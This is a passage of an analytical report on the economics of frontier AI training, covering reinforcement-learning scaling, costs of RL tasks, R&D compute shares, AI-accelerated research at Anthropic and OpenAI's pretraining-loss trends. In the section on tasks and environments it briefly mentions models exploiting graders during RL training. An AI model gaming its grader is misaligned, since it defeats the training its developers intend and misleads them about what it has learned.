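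The longest forecast in the 2025 work covered a factor of 2.8, well short of a tenfold step, while the Marin group forecast its pretraining loss across a factor of 300. The 2025 runs were also small. Even if its chips had run at full speed throughout, the longest run would have used only about 9 x 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^27.

### Ord's argument

The best-known case against scaling RL is *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plots the scores against the compute used for RL, and the other plots them against inference compute, the amount the finished model uses to think about each problem.

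- A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%.
- A hundred times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more.
- A later OpenAI chart shows a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3 taking the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits.
- Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times more pretraining.

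Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the typical jump from one GPT generation to the next. By the same rule, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining would take a thousandfold increase in RL. He calculates that a millionfold increase in RL compute for a model the size of Grok 4 would use five years of the world's electricity production.

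He attributes the poor return to how little the model learns from each attempt. A pass or fail gives at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds only 2% of the time, the average is about 0.14 bits. A hard task may take a million tokens to attempt. The companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that RL provides about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

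However, information per FLOP is a poor measure of value. Most of what a model learns from web pages is irrelevant to solving a given kind of problem, whereas the bit from a grader is directly relevant. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and concludes that it had a far higher return per FLOP than pretraining at that scale.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the slopes. They come from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers, and the models were built when OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute, though they tested it with far less compute than o1 used. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 adds little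 evidence, because he infers how much RL GPT-5 had from the same pattern he wants to confirm.

Another dispute is over how much RL's gains add to the cost of using a model. Ord thinks that RL mostly helps by letting models think for longer, which makes every use more expensive. Epoch AI agrees that this happens at first, but it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some recent models keep improving when they think for far longer per task than they did in training, so a company can train such a model on shorter attempts and still benefit from long ones later.

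Even Ord's pessimistic figures support giving RL a substantial share of training compute. Suppose that the gains from pretraining and RL add up, and that each grows with the logarithm of its compute. If a tenfold increase in RL compute yields a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the best split gives RL a third as much compute as pretraining, or 25% of the total. If better methods have doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, RL's share rises to 40%.

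*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which studies both stages together, points to a similar range. It trained small models to play chess, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, testing many splits of compute between the two stages. For the smallest of four models, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. More pretraining also made RL work better, so the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. But for the larger models, RL mostly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. It hardly changed how many puzzles they could solve in 16 tries, which more pretraining often improved more.

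### From a tiny share to half of the total

The early RL steps were cheap because RL used so little compute to begin with. If RL uses s times as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL multiplies the total by:

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Example | Effect of ten times more RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | DeepSeek-V3, all training after pretraining | 1.02 times |
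| 3.75% | DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 1.3 times |
| 10% | upper estimate for o1 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | Grok 4, according to xAI's chart | 5.5 times |

A company at the top of this table can increase RL compute tenfold by using 2% more compute overall. This was worthwhile even if Ord is right about the slopes, and it probably helps explain why progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and RL became important. But companies quickly run out of such steps. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and at that pace RL goes from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute in six to ten months.

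xAI was the first company to say that it had reached this point. Its *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. xAI also needed new infrastructure and algorithms, which it says made training six times more efficient, and a huge effort to collect problems with checkable answers from outside mathematics and coding. If the two factors multiply, Grok 4 had the equivalent of 60 times as much RL as Grok 3. However, xAI's chart may count chip time rather than FLOP. If so, RL's share of the FLOP was lower, because generation uses less of each chip's speed than pretraining does.

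Cursor later went further with a smaller budget. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled RL 20-fold on the same base model and used more compute after pretraining than the base model's pretraining had taken. The model's coding scores kept rising. This doesn't settle the question for frontier models, because coding is unusually easy to grade and Cursor could concentrate on that one skill.

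Once RL is this large, a tenfold step costs about as much as one in pretraining, and capital matters again. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from another 10 to 100 times as much RL, and then the end of cheap RL scaling. The point about cost is arithmetic and holds however quickly performance improves with RL compute. Academic researchers already face this problem. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the situation to early 2023, when outsiders were losing access to frontier pretraining because it took too many resources.

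### Tasks and environments

Scaling reinforcement learning (RL) requires more problems worth solving, which extra chips don't provide. Each RL task needs a prompt, a grader and an environment, such as a copy of a program's code or an imitation of a website where the model can click and type. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, heard that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

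The example company can estimate how many tasks it needs. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task and 500,000 tokens per attempt, or 32 million tokens. Suppose that RL gets a quarter of the 10^27 FLOP and the model has 1.4 trillion active parameters:

- writing and learning from one token: about 8 x (1.4 x 10^12) = 1.1 x 10^13 FLOP
- one task: 1.1 x 10^13 x 3.2 x 10^7 ≈ 3.6 x 10^20 FLOP
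- tasks in the run: 2.5 x 10^26 / (3.6 x 10^20) ≈ 700,000

At the usual prices, 700,000 tasks would cost $140 million to $1.4 billion. Renting chips for that quarter of the run would cost $450 million to $650 million. With ten times the compute, the company would need only about 3.2 times as many tasks as for its last run, the same factor as for text, because the larger model uses more compute on each task. It would need fewer if attempts got longer or if it repeated tasks within the run, and it can also reuse tasks in later runs.

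Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning tasks, argues that companies should pay more for them. It estimates that, at $15 per million tokens, the compute for one task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 if the company uses the task five times. A bad $200 task can therefore waste compute worth far more than its price. Mechanize has an interest in this conclusion, and $15 is closer to what customers pay for tokens than to what a laboratory's own tokens cost, but the basic point still seems right.

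Money is probably not the main limit here either. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to Barber and Denain, while OpenAI's projected compute budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion. Their interviewees said the hardest part was keeping quality up while making more tasks. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them, make sure they don't paste in a language model's answers, and test each grader repeatedly against cheating.

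Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of its attempts. A better base model makes many old tasks useless before training starts. Companies can automate some of the work of creating tasks, as Cursor did when it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Those synthetic tasks also led to the decompiled bytecode.

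### Invention before engineering

RL is the clearest recent case of a gain that a company could not have bought or built with the methods it already had. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which comes to $200,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. Dozens of companies could have afforded that years earlier, but they didn't know that simple pass-or-fail grading would teach a language model to reason at length, or how to keep such training stable.

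They may also have lacked a good enough base model. The same experiment might have failed on a much weaker model with no successes to reinforce. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later RL. The earlier tenfold increases in pretraining compute, and the engineering behind them, therefore helped make the discovery possible.

Since then, much of the work has become engineering. Khatri and colleagues built their recipe entirely from existing methods, and one of the largest improvements was a fix for rounding. But the choice of method still depends on scale. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will turn out. In more than 1,200 runs, PPO tended to do better with small budgets, while GRPO could match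 it with less training compute when budgets were large. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks, so a company that chooses a method by testing it on short tasks can easily choose the wrong one for long tasks.

For tasks that a program can check, a tenfold increase in RL compute is now mostly a matter of building the system and making enough good tasks. Many valuable tasks have no such check. For instance, unit tests can't show that a program's design will be easy to maintain. Training on those tasks at scale needs a grader that stays reliable while the model learns to exploit it, and finding one is still a research problem.

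## The research bill: experiments, people and AI labour

Working out how to train a model costs far more than the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Roughly a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate what the final runs cost.

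| Company | Period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours and then into dollars, assuming 15 to 35% utilisation in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4 to 23.5%). That figure is too low, though, because the total still includes the experiments for those models.

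The shares are also shares of money, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. If OpenAI's final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a single model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, while OpenAI's ratio is about ten. OpenAI's ratio covers the whole company, including research for later models, so multiplying the price of the 10^27 run by ten would not give the cost of developing that model alone. The ratio is more useful for judging how big a company has to be to do such a run. OpenAI projected spending about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026, not including salaries. If final runs receive the same share of that spending as in 2024, they will get $1.8 billion, which is the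 lowest price for renting enough Blackwell capacity to perform 10^27 FLOP.

In theory, followers should need fewer experiments because they can read what the leaders publish, train on the output of the leaders' models, or simply learn that something works. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and such wide margins of error, the comparison is weak evidence of how much followers save, though it does support the simpler point that most of the money goes to something other than the final run.

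Better data may come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose this measure partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the numbers, which matters because a company can classify the same run as an experiment or a final run, depending on whether it releases the model.

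### How fast methods improve

In return for this spending, a company gets better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They first put 179 models on a single scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. On that scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assume:

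capability = k x ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a fixed recipe gains from compute, and b rises as recipes improve. The team estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of Meta's Llama families, because models in the same family share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grows each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

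The same numbers imply that ten times the compute adds 0.168 x ln 10 ≈ 0.39 to capability, slightly more than the gap between the first GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. The best models gained about 0.55 a year in total, and better methods would have contributed 0.3 of that at fixed compute. That is a little over half, which only just fits Kaplan's view of recent progress.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary because nobody knows k well:

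| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

If compute does little for a model, better methods must explain more of the progress, so a small k produces a large estimate. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. The choice of models also affects the central estimate, which rose to ninefold when the team followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. The formula also assumes that a new method helps equally at every size, which is wrong for some of the most important methods.

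A company could stay at 10^26 FLOP and wait for better methods to match the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, the wait is 15 months. The three families give waits of 9 to 20 months, and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold a year gives 22. Somebody still has to pay for the experiments that improve the methods.

### How much compute a discovery needs

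Many good ideas took little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (July 2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek in V3, and estimated the total FLOP used to develop each one and the speed of the hardware. The requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year. Even so, about half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with no more than eight H100s.

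GPT-2 took roughly 2 x 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around $4,000 on rented H100s in October 2026. But the catalogue leaves out most of what a large experiment budget pays for, because it contains only published ideas that worked. A company also has to test the ideas that fail, and check whether a promising one still helps in a much larger model and alongside the company's other changes. Half of the innovations may also account for much less than half of the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, two changes whose benefit grows with size made up most of the total.

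Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model assumes that methods improve through experiments, and that companies increase experiment compute along with training compute. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the length of task that models can complete both grew at steady rates. Under these assumptions, growth in task length must be proportional to growth in compute, so a slowdown in compute would delay progress through both smaller training runs and slower research. When they applied the model to OpenAI's compute projections, the projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability was seven years later than under the simple trend.

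That large effect rests on an assumption. Compute and methods improved together throughout the period, so we can't tell from the history how fast methods would improve if compute stalled. Barnett's catalogue suggests that research would slow less than the model predicts, at least for ideas that researchers can test in small runs. Whitfill and colleagues are probably closer to the truth for methods that only show their value in large runs.

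### Five to ten people

Repeating an old result takes far less research. In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch, using everything OpenAI had learned. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. OpenAI's paper on the original GPT-4 credited 284 contributors.

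That comparison exaggerates the saving, because many of the 284 worked on evaluation, safety or deployment, and Paino was talking about training. But the guess was based on some experience. Paino said OpenAI had used much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 project to build GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's level, and had needed a much smaller team for GPT-4o's training run.

The repeat is easier because the team already knows which settings work and has software built for a larger job. Faster hardware also helps. The example company's 29,000 H100s could perform GPT-4's 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP in three weeks. Daniel Selsam, another researcher in the conversation, added that just knowing something is possible helps enormously, because the hard part is having the conviction to try it.

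The small team still depends on a cluster, training software and a dataset that other people built and maintain. A new company with ten good engineers and enough money would have to build or buy all of these.

The estimate also doesn't apply to the first run of 10^27 FLOP. The five to ten people in 2025 could skip work that had to be done for the first time for GPT-4. If the company's recipe and software work at the new scale without trouble, a small team might manage the run. If they don't, the company needs people who can find out why, and it can't know in advance how many.

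### When AI writes the code

AI models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training) and research. Engineering has changed first, and according to Air Street Press, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase.

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but writes only for himself here, tried to work out what this means for research. In the simplest version, researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half:

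gain in a researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's result hardly depends on whether code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code can't replace other work, researchers spend less time coding, which frees a lot of time for everything else. AI must then have made coding more than eight times faster to produce the observed increase in code. If code can replace other work, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

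The line count is the weaker part of the argument. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the gain for researchers is a factor of about 2. Researchers may also write programs of little value because writing them has become so easy. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

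Self-reports are even less reliable. In the 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) later asked users of AI tools how much the tools had increased the value of their work, and the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of four times in March 2026. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped as much as letting every employee think, write and hold meetings at four times the normal speed.

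Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because they still need chips for their experiments. Greenblatt uses this rule of thumb:

research progress = labour^0.55 x R&D compute^0.45

A 2.8-fold gain in labour then makes research 1.8 times faster. Doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour or 4.7 times the compute. The exponents are guesses, but they show why Anthropic could describe its overall acceleration as "well short of" a doubling at the start of a quarter and report eight times as much code in that same quarter.

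### METR's estimate for Anthropic

By the autumn of 2026 the overall acceleration had probably reached that level. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

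The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would inflate the apparent acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

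METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no shortage of compute or data that was holding progress back.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the findings but notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a planner would most want to read.

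There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. METR saw the unredacted data and took no payment, and Anthropic's private figures pointed the same way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible.

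The 80% is much weaker than the doubling. The 2024 acceleration that came with reasoning models was about as large, and it happened well before AI wrote most of anyone's code, so a good new method can double the pace without AI labour. The test that Ho and colleagues use to detect such changes also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises the different objection that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company also gives them more chips, since they have more ideas to test. If it gives them K times as many, then by Greenblatt's formula labour contributes 55% of the joint effect and compute 45%. AI labour would account for 44 points of METR's 80%, and R&D compute for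 36.

That is probably an upper limit for compute. Extra chips have to be diverted from customers or from training, and in a tight market each additional one costs more. If Anthropic raised R&D compute only by the square root of K, AI's share would be 57%. The dispute is partly about accounting, because one could credit AI with the extra experiments it made worthwhile. Either way, Tadepalli's point holds for a company's budget, because cheaper labour gives the company a reason to spend more on experiments. AI may well raise the research bill as a result.

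### Compute and judgement

If METR is right, the effect on researchers must be very large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it from the outside. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate goes like this:

- Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. If each normally contributes half, and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double.
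- If labour and experiment compute matter equally for finding methods, and compute again keeps its old pace, labour has to rise by 3^2, or ninefold.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required gain keeps rising. Cotra's guess for the end of 2026 is about tenfold.

Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about 12 times. The numbers agree, but self-reports have been misleading before. If R&D compute also rose faster than usual, as Tadepalli suspects, the required gain in labour is smaller. Cotra stresses that ten times the labour here means a researcher who does everything ten times faster, which is worth more than ten researchers, so hiring probably couldn't have had the same effect.

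AI labour mostly helps the example company with engineering. Agents can write much of the software for checkpoints, data filtering and RL environments, and can test it on small clusters. They can't shorten a 100-day run by writing code faster, and finding a fault that appears only on 290,000 chips still requires that many chips. If the company can get capable agents, engineering is still necessary but easier to obtain, which weakens the claim that it is the main problem.

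Judgement has been slower to automate. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI contributed mainly by carrying out engineering work, rather than through research judgement. Even in November, METR reported that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic had seen signs that this could change soon. Anthropic measures AI-led work partly to detect that change, tracking whether AI only assists people or makes consequential decisions, such as which research direction to follow.

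Until then, people decide which experiments get the chips. Moskovitz's team at Anthropic asks whether answering a question would make Claude smarter, and drops questions that are merely interesting. The choice becomes harder when ideas are plentiful and easy to code, because tests near full size are still expensive. At the H100 prices of October 2026, a hundred tests of 10^26 FLOP would cost $19 billion, OpenAI's projected R&D compute budget for the year.

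## What limited the frontier runs of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recorded conversation of April 2025 is a rare first-hand account of an attempted tenfold step. The team wanted GPT-4.5 to be ten times smarter than GPT-4. By OpenAI's convention, a full version number represents a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a version number represents a tenfold increase. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that GPT-4.5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI also counted better methods, because three times the compute, used 3.3 times as efficiently, is equivalent to about ten times the compute.

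### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

The GPT-4.5 project took about two years, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the conversation. OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming and began planning about a year before the run. It made several large test runs and checked at a series of model sizes that each planned change kept its benefit as models grew. For the last six to nine months, model designers and systems engineers worked on the design together. The project took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

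Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so the run had to span several. The team began with many known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed the run too long. New hardware also fails often at first, and the failure rate dropped only as the engineers came to understand the hardware.

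One bug made the run crash about once every hundred to once every thousand updates, or every half hour to five and a half hours at 20 seconds an update. Ordinary hardware faults stop a cluster of tens of thousands of chips about as often, so the team could easily have dismissed the crashes. The engineers were also chasing several other symptoms that seemed unrelated, and when they voted on the most likely cause, the right answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for AI software. OpenAI mostly uses its own GPU routines but falls back on PyTorch for minor operations, and one of those ran code that most users never reach. When an engineer fixed the bug, all the symptoms disappeared.

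Early in the GPT-4.5 run, the team's status tracker put the finish about two years away, and the date moved closer as the engineers made repairs like this and sped up the software. Engineering was necessary in the sense used here, because the run would not have finished in a reasonable time without it. Money was necessary too, but OpenAI had already spent it, and more chips would not have helped much with a software bug that would also have crashed a larger cluster.

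A shortage of ideas limited the value of the GPT-4.5 run, though it did not threaten the run itself. The team said OpenAI had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but was short of data in some areas for GPT-4.5. The team also thought there was a limit to how deep an insight a GPT model can draw from its data. Researchers had spent decades on making better use of compute and far less time on getting more from each token. The team expected data efficiency to improve through many small gains of 10% or 20%. The finished model was also expensive to run, and OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times its price for GPT-4o.

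Tootoonchian's first requirement for the next tenfold step was better fault tolerance, designed together with the training job so that the run would not need close attention from staff. The system behind GPT-4.5 had been at the limit of what the team could manage. He also wanted the network to work around its own faults without involving the training software. The team expected that somebody would eventually train on 10 million GPUs, but only semi-synchronously, with parts of the system not waiting for one another. Meta and Google have since tested similar systems, so much of that engineering now exists, but learning more from the same data is still a research problem.

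### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, which follows pretraining and by then consisted largely of reinforcement learning.

Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods allowed a model to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that used to need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is an estimate based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

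The new methods let OpenAI beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced something better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do this. Every RL experiment takes longer and costs more on a larger model, because the model has to write out all its attempts. A larger RL run also needs more tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed RL as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Lower serving costs may have played a part, but OpenAI could also have achieved those by distilling a large model (training a small one to imitate it).

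OpenAI could afford GPT-5's final training run, which took a small part of the company's R&D compute spending. That spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But if reasoning training had not been invented, a model of GPT-5's size would have been worse than GPT-4.5. A larger GPT-5 would have needed a better-tested RL recipe and more tasks to train on, and both take time to develop even when a company can pay for them.

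Epoch AI also forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because RL would soon be too large a part of the total to expand at little cost. The forecast has probably come true, although nobody outside OpenAI can check without a published figure. OpenAI could easily afford to exceed GPT-4.5's 6.4 x 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $120 million on H100s at October 2026 prices, less than 1% of the company's projected R&D compute budget for the year.

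Its broader forecast, that training compute would return to its old rate of growth for a while, looks weaker. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, it would have reached about 2.6 x 10^27 FLOP by March 2026. The largest runs may have come closer to that than outsiders know, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, under five times as much as GPT-4.

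### Loss begins to fall again

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The GPT-4.5 team had already described the company's codebase as its best test material because it is not on the public internet. A model that had seen the test during training would appear more capable than it is.

The losses below are OpenAI's figures as overfeed.news reports them, with the typical probability of the right token that each one implies:

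| Model or range | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR fitted two straight lines to the loss data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The factor depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

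A large part of that factor comes from how little loss had fallen before. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The exception in between was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI thus reached that level in early 2025, went back to models with higher loss, and returned to it in 2026, so some of the fall since February only brings loss back to where it was with GPT-4.5.

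The change is also less dramatic over a longer period. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.058 a year. Since February, it has fallen at 2.7 times that average rate.

Mowshowitz also passes on a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected its loss measurements for the new tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry more information, and loss per token would rise by about 0.05 without the model getting any worse. A rise that size would hide more than two years of progress at the old rate. The uncorrected change could make the flat period look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

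Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tests them on code. Ivanov found little sign of this problem in 19 open-weight reasoning models. Their losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly, and his results did not depend on which he used. This partly answers Ord's concern, but OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than those models' developers did. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. The fall in 2026 is probably real, but the exact factor of seven deserves little weight.

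Techkoll reports that two broader measures of capability, Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's index, did not start rising faster in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss dropped. In a rough research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to reason before answering. If OpenAI mainly improved that ability until 2025 and mainly improved the base model afterwards, total capability could have grown steadily while loss first stalled and then dropped. This fits what is known about GPT-5, but the researchers offer it only as a hypothesis.

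### Three explanations for the break

The loss could have started to fall faster because OpenAI found better methods, because AI sped up OpenAI's research, or because OpenAI fixed its pretraining and made increases in compute that it had postponed.

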